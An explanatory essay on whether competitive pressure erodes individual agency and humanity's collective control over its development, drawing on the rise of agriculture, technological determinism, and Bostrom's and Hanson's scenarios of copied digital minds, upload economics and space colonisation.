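# Loss of human agency in the long run of technological change, and whether policy could reverse it

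## What would it mean for humans to lose control of their development?

Technology shapes how people live, and over a long enough period it may change what people are. Philosophers, economists and researchers on existential risk have asked who, if anyone, chooses the direction of that change. One answer is that nobody does, because people, firms and states adopt whatever helps them compete, and those that hold back lose ground. On this view, competition leads to a world that almost nobody living in it would have chosen. If that is right, and if future technologies can alter minds and bodies, individuals could end up with little say over their own lives, and humanity as a whole with little say over what it becomes.

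Humans could lose control of their development without anyone ordering it. Suppose a company sells a brain implant that lets accountants work twice as fast. An accountant who dislikes the idea can refuse at first, but once most of her rivals have accepted, she has to get the implant or change careers. Her government could ban implants, but neighbouring countries would then pull ahead with faster accountants, engineers and soldiers. After a few decades nearly everyone has an implant, although nobody decided that humans should have them. The cause is competitive pressure, the tendency of more competitive people, firms, states or minds to displace those that hold back, whatever anyone wants.

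### Individual agency and collective control

The accountant has too little individual agency, which is a person's power to shape their own life by their own choices. Her government has too little collective control, which is humanity's power to choose the direction in which it develops, through any institutions, including treaties, parliaments, a world government or something nobody has invented yet.

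Collective control requires only some arrangement through which people can choose a direction and make sure it is followed. A city can have a building code, for example, even though few of its residents helped draft it. Some people think the idea of collective control is confused. Edward Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, calls it "patently absurd" to imagine 7.8 billion people jointly controlling anything. He would be right if collective control required everyone to take part directly in every decision.

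In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control rarely define it. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. On their account, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them later. That person or group also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and smaller goals that fit the larger one. Control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it.

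Individual agency and collective control are then the same ability, exercised by one person or by humanity as a whole. The first step is setting goals, which a person can usually do easily, but humanity mostly fails at it because it has no settled way of deciding what it wants collectively.

People can control their own lives without humanity controlling its long-run future, and the reverse is also possible. A citizen of a rich democracy chooses her own job, religion and spouse, but no institution chooses the long-run direction of the world's technology. Conversely, a world government could hold humanity to a chosen course for a thousand years and assign every citizen a job at birth. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives another example in a footnote to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People in the film *The Matrix*, who lie in pods while machines feed them a simulated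 world, may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, though they have far less control over their own lives.

Humans could lose control of their development without anyone dying or any machine seizing power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi observes that many writers contrast a future that humanity chooses with only two alternatives, extinction and takeover by out-of-control AI. His paper is about another possibility, in which humanity survives and no AI takes over, but competition still determines the outcome. The distinction affects which remedies could work, since perfectly obedient AI would not stop the firms using it from competing. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. Work on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence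 as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, starts from the same premise.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when rivalry among people, firms or states pushes the world onto a course that hardly anyone would have picked. Such a future differs persistently and significantly from the one that the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have chosen if they could have deliberately set the world's course. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unhappy still counts as chosen if the dominant actors could have bargained their way to it. Competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, doesn't make a future evolutionary either. Failures of coordination also contribute to nuclear war and pandemics, but Assadi reserves the term for competition that continues without an early extinction.

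The definition does not specify whether the result is good or how many people do the choosing. A future that a dozen rulers picked for everyone else would count as chosen, so avoiding an evolutionary future does not guarantee individual agency.

Three more terms come up constantly in this literature, and they all refer to things that do not yet exist.

- An upload is a mind that runs on a computer, built from a detailed scan of a brain. Other names for it are brain emulation and "em".
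- Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build objects with atomic precision, using machines the size of molecules.
- A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A world government would be one, but so might a dominant AI or a set of rules that everyone is bound to follow.

### The rise of agriculture

The main historical evidence that competition can lead humanity somewhere it did not choose is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming, which nearly all of the world's people made over roughly the last 12,000 years. Assadi attributes the change to competition between communities. Farming yields more food from the same area of land, so farming societies supported larger populations. When those growing populations fought foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands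 of years few were left.

Early farmers were often in worse health than the people they replaced. Research from the 1980s onward has linked the transition to farming to shorter adults and more signs of bone disease. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, the emerging explanation is that early farmers ran a higher risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients and caught more infections once they settled in one place. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found falling stature in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reconstructs the body size of 407 men and women from Central and Southeast Europe and describes impaired growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

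Farmers were often less healthy than foragers, but they were not always worse off. Recent work has found more exceptions. In some regions stature held steady or rose, and a few of these cases involve wet-rice farming, which gave higher yields. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers in many regions differed less than the classic studies suggested.

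The evidence is mixed on how far farmers pushed foragers out. Researchers at Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology adapted an ecological model of predators and prey, treating farmers as the predators and foragers as the prey, and used radiocarbon dates to estimate population size. Their lead author, Alfredo Cortell-Nicolau, says in the University of Cambridge's *New mathematical modelling approach provides insight into the pivotal role of demography* that population growth and extra deaths from competition between the two groups were decisive in shaping the transition. That fits Assadi's account well, but a genetic study is harder to reconcile with simple conquest. The University of Geneva's *In the Neolithic, agriculture took root gradually* (2025) reports that its scientists compared simulations with data from 67 prehistoric individuals and concluded that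 European foragers and Anatolian farmers lived side by side and gradually interbred.

Whether humans chose farming depends on whether we mean individuals or the whole species. Cortell-Nicolau says in the Max Planck Society's *Modelling the demography of agricultural transitions* that humans "were not just passive participants" in the shift to farming, and he is surely right, because somebody decided to plant each field. But nobody decided that the whole species should farm. Stone Age people had no way to put that question to one another, let alone enforce an answer. The biologist and popular historian Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", and Assadi replies that it can't have been a mistake, because no one chose it.

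The weaker part of Assadi's argument is the claim that most people would *probably* not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life. Bones give this some support, but they record height and illness, and foragers may have cared more about other things, such as raising more children or staying in one place. Agriculture shows that a species can change its whole way of life without deciding to, but it is less clear evidence that people would have decided against the change.

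### Did anyone ever have control?

In his post, Garfinkel objects that if nobody chose agriculture, it is odd to worry that humanity might now *lose* control of its future. He points out that over the past ten thousand years, no one decided that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would grow stricter. He thinks the transition to the modern world was no more deliberate. As long as competitive pressure or random drift is strong, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future."

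Lee reaches the same conclusion from engineering. After forty years of writing software, he came to think of engineers as sources of mutation in an evolutionary process. He borrows an image from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Each boat is a copy of another, and a badly made one sinks before anyone copies it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He still thinks people can nudge the process, as gentle pushes can turn a supertanker.

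Garfinkel thinks people should replace the phrase with something more precise rather than dismiss the worry, and he offers several candidates. Even the most powerful individuals might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating strongly and then locking certain things in. He was writing about AI, but he notes that all of these could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. He draws a comparison with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which failed much more because of politics than engineering.

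"Losing" collective control seems best understood as missing the opportunity to gain it. One reply to Garfinkel's post argues that humanity may never have controlled its future and may still lose the *potential* to do so. Similarly, someone who has never owned a house can lose the chance to buy one. Garfinkel says missing that chance is bad only if the generation that took control would have chosen something better than what would have happened otherwise. This is a large condition, and a reader who distrusts the people likely to be in charge could reasonably think it fails.

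Individuals already have agency in varying amounts, and they can lose it in the ordinary sense of having less than before. The claim that "humans" are losing control could mean that people will be less free than they are now, or that the species will miss its first real chance to direct its own development. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other.

### Technological determinism

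Agriculture is one case, and the helplessness of Stone Age people could explain it. Technological determinism is the view that technology usually develops and spreads in ways that people can't resist, and its best-known advocate wrote about the twentieth century.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published *La Technique* in 1954, and it appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society* (The New Atlantis, *Confronting the Technological Society*). Ellul used "technique" to mean not only machines but the whole body of efficient methods in every area of life, including administration, advertising and medicine. He held that these methods form a system in which a change to any one affects all the others. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* lists the system's features in Ellul's account, including autonomy, universality and "self-augmentation", which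 is growth that feeds on itself. A society that tried to refuse one method would face pressure to adopt it because the others depend on it. A hospital that wants to do without computers, for instance, still has to deal with insurers, laboratories and suppliers that use them. People still make choices, but they choose the efficient option so regularly that values other than efficiency stop influencing the result.

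Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, joked that this was the gloom of a man "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper." More serious criticism came from a later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists. They studied inventions up close and found that people with ideologies and interests made the decisions, not "technique," and often had no clear notion of what they were building. Even the shape of the bicycle was unsettled for a long time. Some constructivists also objected on moral grounds that talk of inevitability gives an excuse to people who could have done otherwise.

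Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, tried to reconcile the two camps in a 2015 paper. He restated the argument in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He had noticed that scholars who study technology in close detail tend to find choice, while those who study it over centuries tend to find something like necessity, and he thinks both are seeing something real. He compares them to scientists who study waves, some by looking at wind and others by looking at thrown rocks. They all laugh at a colleague who claims that the Moon raises the water, because he can't explain how, but he is right about the tides.

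Dafoe's mechanism for history is military and economic competition. A standard argument against determinism is that technology forces nobody to do anything and merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." In steps, it works like this:

1. A new technology appears, and at first each group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group puts it to a use that brings more wealth or more military strength.
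3. That group's advantage begins to press on its neighbours, through trade, through war or through the fear of war.
4. The neighbours adopt the technology, or they lose resources to those who have.

Small local choices can escape all this for a long time because they take few resources and threaten nobody. But a way of life that needs resources to continue, or that has armed neighbours, will eventually be subject to it.

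Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely forgotten. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return the next year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island, and that a people on the open steppe could not have done the same. Japan also shows that a society can have collective control over technology while individuals have little agency, since the regime that steered the country away from firearms was a rigid feudal order with samurai at the top.

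One clear case is weak support for a theory of history, and Dafoe acknowledges that most cases are messier. People usually respond to competition before it arrives, by copying whoever looks powerful or reforming because they fear falling behind. A critic can then say that ideology, not competition, drove the change. The theory also risks explaining everything, because its defenders can always interpret an absence of open conflict as conflict that people foresaw. Milner and Solstad's statistical work in *Technological Change and the International System* provides broader evidence by testing Dafoe's mechanism across many countries. They argue that the amount of competition among states affects how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of technology, and that countries adopt it to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

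Dafoe's claim is also conditional, and much weaker than Ellul's. People can refuse a technology where competition is mild, a barrier keeps rivals out, or the technology gives no great advantage. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, still defends the unconditional version in an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can influence which technologies arrive first. On Dafoe's account, which of them is right depends on how strong the competition is in each case.

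### Why the present may be unusual

Much in the modern world looks like free choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi thinks this makes their energy more expensive and causes illness from pollution. Some political constitutions have lasted for centuries, and features of the major religions for far longer, though they are not obviously the most competitive arrangements available. Commenters on Garfinkel's post gave the example of vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with parts of China with a similar climate and crops. Fear of invasion is an implausible explanation for Britain's housing policy, and Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

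Garfinkel accepts that variation of this kind matters and can be very persistent, but he thinks technology and economics have mattered more over the longest spans. His intuition is that the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC if technology and the economy had stood still, though it's hard to see how anyone would measure this. Some of the counterexamples may also be weaker than they look, since a religion that seems useless in competition might survive because it holds its followers together.

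Assadi largely accepts the evidence of free choice but questions whether that freedom will last. One reason is that it depends partly on wealth. People today live far above subsistence on average, so they can keep up practices that leave them materially worse off. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population could then keep rising until income per person fell back to subsistence, as was normal before the industrial revolution, and people would have nothing to spare for such practices.

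His other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to keep up. An institution that suits one level of technology will displace its rivals only if that level lasts long enough, and for the past two centuries none has. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a sensible complaint only when the next war will be very different. If technological change slows down or stops, selection will have the time it needs, and whichever practices compete best under the final technology could dominate indefinitely. He adds that competition may by then have changed what people value, so that even a later generation with the power to choose would base its choices on values shaped by competition.

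Both arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold. The argument from wealth depends on population growing until it uses up the surplus, but birth rates in rich countries have fallen. A defender can answer that groups that keep having many children will eventually outnumber the rest, but for humans that would take many generations, and customs could change in the meantime. The argument from speed depends on technology levelling off, and nobody knows when or whether it will. Assadi treats the matter as open. He thinks that advanced AI could let a civilisation preserve its values far better than writing and human memory do, and that any of three conditions might keep competition from deciding the outcome: world government, strong coordination between states, or strong defensive advantage.

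For human beings, the return of strong selection looks slow and avoidable, largely because people take about twenty years to produce a new generation and cannot make exact copies of themselves. An upload, being software, could multiply as fast as someone could supply computers to run it, and its owner could edit it between copies. This is why Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop this line of thought, set his bleakest scenarios among digital minds.

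## What happens to individuals when minds can be copied and edited?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives two reasons to doubt that biological evolution, culture and technology will go on improving things. He calls the belief that they will the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. Someone might hold this view because evolution turned simple replicators into creatures that think and talk, and in the last few centuries culture and technology have brought people longer lives and far more wealth.

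Life's long run of progress on Earth is poor evidence that the future will go well, for two reasons. First, the progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before anything evolves that could wonder about its own origins. Everyone who does wonder would then live on one of the few lucky planets and look back on a long run of progress, whether life's prospects were good or terrible. Second, even if intelligent life was almost bound to arise, nothing guarantees that we would like whatever comes after it.

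Bostrom develops the second reason through two scenarios in which minds and societies grow ever more complex while everything we care about disappears. He doesn't predict either scenario. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution leads there by default or that it doesn't.

### Hiring out the mind

The first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", begins when some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI improve until engineers can isolate a single faculty, such as arithmetic or language, and connect it to faculties from other uploaded minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An upload can then do its accounts by renting time on an arithmetic module that is better than its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an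 executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans for pleasure. These uploads are less efficient than their rivals, who displace them over time.

Every step in this story is voluntary. The upload keeps its individual agency in the sense that nobody overrules it, and each purchase leaves it better off by its own standards. In a reply to Bostrom on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey explains why it is hard to stop. If he could give up one millionth of the features he cares about and double the other 999,999, he would be on a slippery slope, because the next trade would look just as good. He notes that he already leaves navigation to a GPS. He expects incentives to push in a bad direction until only one identifiable thing remains to lose. His small consolation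 is that he expects selfish motives to provide little pressure to give up that last thing.

In the end, there might be only single modules, huge colonies of modules, or minds as complex as ours but built quite differently. Bostrom considers whether these would matter morally by looking at things above and below the human level today. A corporation is large and intricate, but most people assume that it feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and they dissolve it without guilt when it stops serving anyone. They also see nothing wrong with deleting computer code. A world containing only such things could be richer and more intelligent than ours and still have nobody in it whose welfare counted. Bostrom fears that the machines that win would not be conscious, because consciousness might not help them compete, but he does not object to minds made of silicon.

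Individuality could fade well before consciousness does. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought that minds which outsource much of their thinking might become less and less distinct as individuals. If a thousand uploaded minds rent the same executive module, it's hard to say in what sense each is still choosing its own life.

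### All work and no fun

In the second scenario everyone stays conscious, but the things that make life worth living become rare or vanish. People joke, dance, fall in love, play games and raise children partly because evolution gave them tastes that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Those tastes might not help in a different economy. Bostrom imagines that the fittest way of life could be endless repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

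Assadi describes how selection could lead to an evolutionary future. Owners or employers copy the digital minds that do their jobs best, and over many rounds the minds become better at focusing and more committed to work. They might also come to enjoy it more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Digital minds could lose traits that are no longer useful, as whales lost their feet, and their goals could change along the way.

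Workers who love their jobs are very different from workers who are terrified of failing. McCluskey isn't very worried about minds being made fearful, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without losing much of what he values. That is possible, but competition would favor whichever minds produce more, and nobody knows whether joy or fear would make an edited mind more productive. Philosophers also disagree about whether a world of contented drudges would be a good one.

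### Why copying removes the brakes on population

Bostrom argues that human nature is in "an evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our desires no longer fit the conditions we live in. This is his answer to the reasonable objection that humans have always been evolving and still do things for fun, such as holding parties. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but no strong desire to reproduce as such. Before modern contraception, those desires were enough to keep births high. Now couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

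If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, selection would probably close this gap, and cultural selection might do so before genetic selection. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. At the other extreme, he mentions a movement whose supporters have sworn off having children so that humanity can die out, a belief that few people will inherit.

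Uploads could multiply much faster than biological humans, because an upload's copy is an adult from its first moment, with all the skills of the original. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, and that AI systems could reproduce just as quickly. He is confident that at least some people alive today would upload if they could and make as many copies of themselves as possible. A few such people would be enough to start this growth.

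Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. If minds could be copied freely, the population could outgrow the economy and quickly return incomes to the subsistence level that Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

In an invented example, a thousand uploads double their number every week by copying themselves, while the economy doubles every month. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives monthly doubling as the economist Robin Hanson's baseline for the economy of a society of uploads, and puts the present doubling time at about 15 years.

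| Time | Uploads | Economy (start = 1) | Output per upload (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 weeks | 8.2 million | 8 | 1/1,024 |
| 26 weeks | 67 billion | 64 | about one millionth |
| 52 weeks | 4.5 quintillion | 4,096 | about one trillionth |

Over the year the population doubles 52 times and the economy 12 times, so output per head falls by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. If the first uploads had incomes a thousand times their running costs, the surplus would be gone after 13 weeks. Making them a thousand times richer again would delay this by only another 13 weeks.

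No actual population would reach the last row, because every copy needs a computer to run on. Growth would stop earlier, either because a rule limits copying or because uploads become too poor to afford the hardware for another copy. A generous welfare state would not prevent that poverty, because a government that guaranteed every upload an income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. The exact rates don't matter much, since slower copying only postpones the result as long as the population grows faster than the economy.

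Settling space would not help for long. If people expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they controlled would grow with the cube of time. Bostrom points out that this is only polynomial growth, while unchecked population growth is exponential. After a century of expansion, the settled sphere would need another century to become eight times as large, whereas the uploads in the table become eight times as numerous in three weeks. Even an ordinary human population that doubled every 25 years would grow sixteenfold in that second century, and the gap would widen in the third.

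### A society of copies

Hanson had worked on the same problem for a decade before Bostrom's paper. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he suggested that fast and cheap copying "may once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force". The uploads that spread would be those that valued life even when it was hard or short. Wages would fall, although total wealth would rise.

More than twenty years later, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, turned this into the most detailed picture anyone has drawn of a society of copied minds, down to its cooling pipes and its swearing. His method is to assume that brain emulations, or ems, are cheap, and then to apply standard economics, physics and social science to work out what follows. A few assumptions carry most of the weight:

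- Engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but they understand brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks.
- Ems arrive when other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human abilities, so there is plenty of work for them.
- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

Supply and demand set wages. As Hanson explained to Gizmodo, the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware an em runs on, plus the cost of training an em for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for it. Spreading the training cost over many copies makes it almost nothing per copy. If a firm spends ten million dollars training one lawyer and makes a million copies, training adds ten dollars to the cost of each. Hanson estimates that after about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found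 about 1,000 useful tweaks, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

Hanson states two conditions for this in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and ems must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. The first condition is easy to meet, because copies of one willing and capable mind could fill every vacancy in its trade. A union of ems would also be fragile, because copies of a single member who defied it could replace all the others.

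Hanson's ems are poor, but they don't go hungry, fall ill or feel physical pain unless someone wants them to. They spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds, though they have little of it because they may work twelve hours of each subjective day. Most are at the age when people in their job are most productive, which he puts at 50 or more. Copies called "spurs", which start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end when it is over, do most of the work. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, and many of their tasks take only an hour. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they chose not to remember, rather than as a death.

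The typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it lives through a year in under nine hours. Economic growth therefore seems much slower to ems than it would to humans. If output doubles every month, a typical em experiences more than 80 years between doublings. The whole era might last a year or two by the calendar, which is one or two thousand years for the ems.

Very few people would have descendants in this world. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Copies would trust their clan more than people now trust their families, and some writers think such groups might come to act as single organisms. Everyone outside the successful clans would be retired, rarely copied or never scanned. Ordinary humans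 could no longer earn wages and would have to live off what they owned.

An em in one of these clans has some individual agency. Some ems can veto new copies of themselves, and most fear that their minds will be stolen and then enslaved or tortured. But an em that would rather work six hours a day has little bargaining power, because an employer can copy one that accepts twelve. The bioethicist James Hughes called the 1994 version of this scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in 2006 he and Hanson argued about it on a mailing list. Hughes wanted redistribution and a basic income. Hanson answered that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that redistribution would not address the cause. Wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if someone used population controls "far more Draconian" than China's at the time to prevent most uploads from existing. Stopping selection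 would also require tight limits on the number of copies of each individual.

He seems right about the mechanism. A tax on uploads changes who gets the money but doesn't stop the more willing minds from multiplying, unless it is heavy enough to act as a limit on copying.

### How far to trust the picture

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, questions whether anyone can forecast in this much detail. Hanson cites past forecasters who did well, but Alexander replies that almost all of them looked only ten to thirty years ahead and mostly predicted simple numbers. The one comparable case is a 1900 article by John Watkins, and Alexander counts only eight of its 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. A long chain of inferences about swearing and city layout deserves even less trust than Watkins's predictions, though the claim about wages needs fewer steps.

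Another objection is more damaging to the human side of the book. Writing for Econlib (2016), Caplan complains that Hanson often reasons by analogy, assuming that ems will do what humans do in the same situation because they are copies of humans. Yet Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan thinks they would pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint, and that most of the book's detail would then be roughly backwards. Hanson does allow for selection, and he expects ems to be unusually conscientious, gritty and hard-working. But he also expects them to be married, religious and extraverted, because such people are more productive today. Caplan's argument is stronger, because employers who can choose from the whole human race need not settle for the average productive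 person. If he's right, Hanson's society would look much more like Bostrom's second scenario.

In his review of the book, McCluskey (*The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor, 2016) says its most uncertain assumptions are those that depend on human-level intelligence being hard to understand. Hanson published the book before chatbots such as ChatGPT, and his expectation that uploads would arrive well before capable AI now looks like its weakest part. An age of em may never come, but the argument about population and wages applies to any mind that runs as software and can do a job.

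### Selection among space colonists

Competition between copied minds could also play out over much longer times and distances. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what kind of colonists would end up at the frontier of a civilisation spreading between the stars. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. He also assumes the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to take effect.

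In the model, a colony grows at an "oasis" such as a star for some time and then launches N seeds towards other oases. On average, one in every A seeds survives the journey, so each colony at the edge of settled space has G = N/A successors.

If G were greater than 1 at the very front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. They would have fewer successors than their neighbours, but still more than one each, and they would pull ahead. Their descendants would form the new front, and the same thing could happen again, stopping only when G equals 1, because colonists who went any faster would die out. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that anyone can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. A colony there might launch a million seeds, of which one survives on average.

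Colonists face a harsher version of what happens to the ems. A colony that pauses to enjoy its star falls behind, and others take the next star. Policing would be very difficult. In a 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson noted that if some colonists slip ahead of the main wave, the effort needed to catch them grows roughly exponentially with their lead.

The result depends heavily on there being many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make short hops between settlements, with one in which probes travel very long distances in a single trip. Long hops mean fewer generations, so selection has less opportunity to work, and competition might favour other strategies. Hanson (2008) says that the behaviour of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they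 coordinate strongly before the colonists leave, the later competition may never start.

### Are human-like minds the efficient unit?

Bostrom himself raises the most direct objection to his first scenario. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module designed for it, and both might need an executive module designed for them. In that case the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind, and outsourcing would stop early. Economists have a similar theory about firms, dating back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase. A company buys some things from outsiders and does others itself, depending on what it costs to find suppliers, agree terms and check the work. If minds face similarly high costs when they outsource, they will do most of their thinking themselves.

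He answers that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy and which can't exchange signals with other brains at high speed. Without those limits, the best design might be quite different. Hanson, by contrast, expects the complexity of minds to prevent large changes, so ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting.

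Hanson and McCluskey disagree about how soon anyone will understand brains well enough to take them apart. Hanson may well be right about the early years, when the complexity of brains could protect human-like minds. But that protection might not last. The era he describes lasts only a year or two, and McCluskey thinks it is unstable anyway because some stranger kind of intelligence would probably change it.

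### Could play survive as a signal?

Humans lived close to subsistence for most of their history, yet they still sang and danced. One explanation is that such displays are signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can carry a huge tail, so the tail is good evidence of health, and peahens evolved to like it. Wit, music and generosity may work the same way among people. If future minds also need to show one another their worth, play and perhaps even consciousness could survive because they help them do so.

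Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three answers. First, much of the display in nature comes from sexual selection, and uploads don't need sex to reproduce. Second, advanced minds could prove their qualities with less waste. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on financial statements and property deeds than on the applicant's watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Third, many displays have no value in themselves, and future ones could be beautiful or ugly. Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men sometimes prove their toughness through gang violence.

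The second answer is the strongest. Copies of the same person already know what the others can do, and Hanson expects ems to show off less than we do because they are poorer and know one another better. Signalling might preserve some activity that uses up effort or resources, but there is little reason to expect that we would value it.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and the activities we value for their own sake. He describes two ways others could outcompete them. Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, as animals do when a better-adapted species moves in. Or they could survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

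If property rights are respected, an upload that already owns its hardware and some investments doesn't have to compete for jobs. It can spend its time on poetry while others work. But suppose a group of these poets owns everything at the start of a year, and over that year their wealth quadruples while the economy grows 4,096-fold. They would then own about a tenth of one per cent of the world. They would have kept their individual agency but lost nearly all their influence over where the world is going. Whether that is a disaster for them depends on whether they wanted to live well or to have a say in what happened next.

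Bostrom thinks even this case would be a disaster, since the fitness-maximisers would consume matter, space and sunlight that others could have put to better use. He also doubts that the poets' property would be safe. Powerful newcomers could seize it openly or influence governments to pass laws that favour them. Even secure property rights would not cover what nobody owns yet, including almost the whole universe. Hanson, however, observes that we rarely kill or rob retired people, although they no longer earn wages. The comparison has limits, because today's retirees vote, have working children, and belong to a group that most workers expect to join, while few ems could expect to become human.

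Eudaemonic agents would not necessarily die out in an open struggle, even though they are less efficient than their rivals. Bostrom notes that intelligent agents, unlike competing plants or animals, can form alliances, and there is no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side and all their rivals on the other. If technology lets minds commit themselves permanently and verifiably, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. War would be a destructive and dangerous way to reach a settlement, and Bostrom would prefer people to reach one peacefully.

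### Does selection favour patience?

The argument so far assumes that agents who value something other than growth will grow more slowly. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has also written about competition among uploads, challenges this on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines two civilisations that start to colonise the universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman thinks the two would end up with nearly equal shares, because the Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed first and build their happy societies afterwards.

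The Eudaimonians' extra burden is tiny. A probe must already carry an AI system, maps of the sky and plans for building factories. An instruction to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to what it stores, and since most of the probe is fuel and machinery, it might slow the journey by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a much smaller difference than random accidents along the way would make. The race ends before this lag matters, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an infinite universe without this expansion, the lag would eventually be fatal. Error-correcting codes can keep the instruction intact from one copy to the next.

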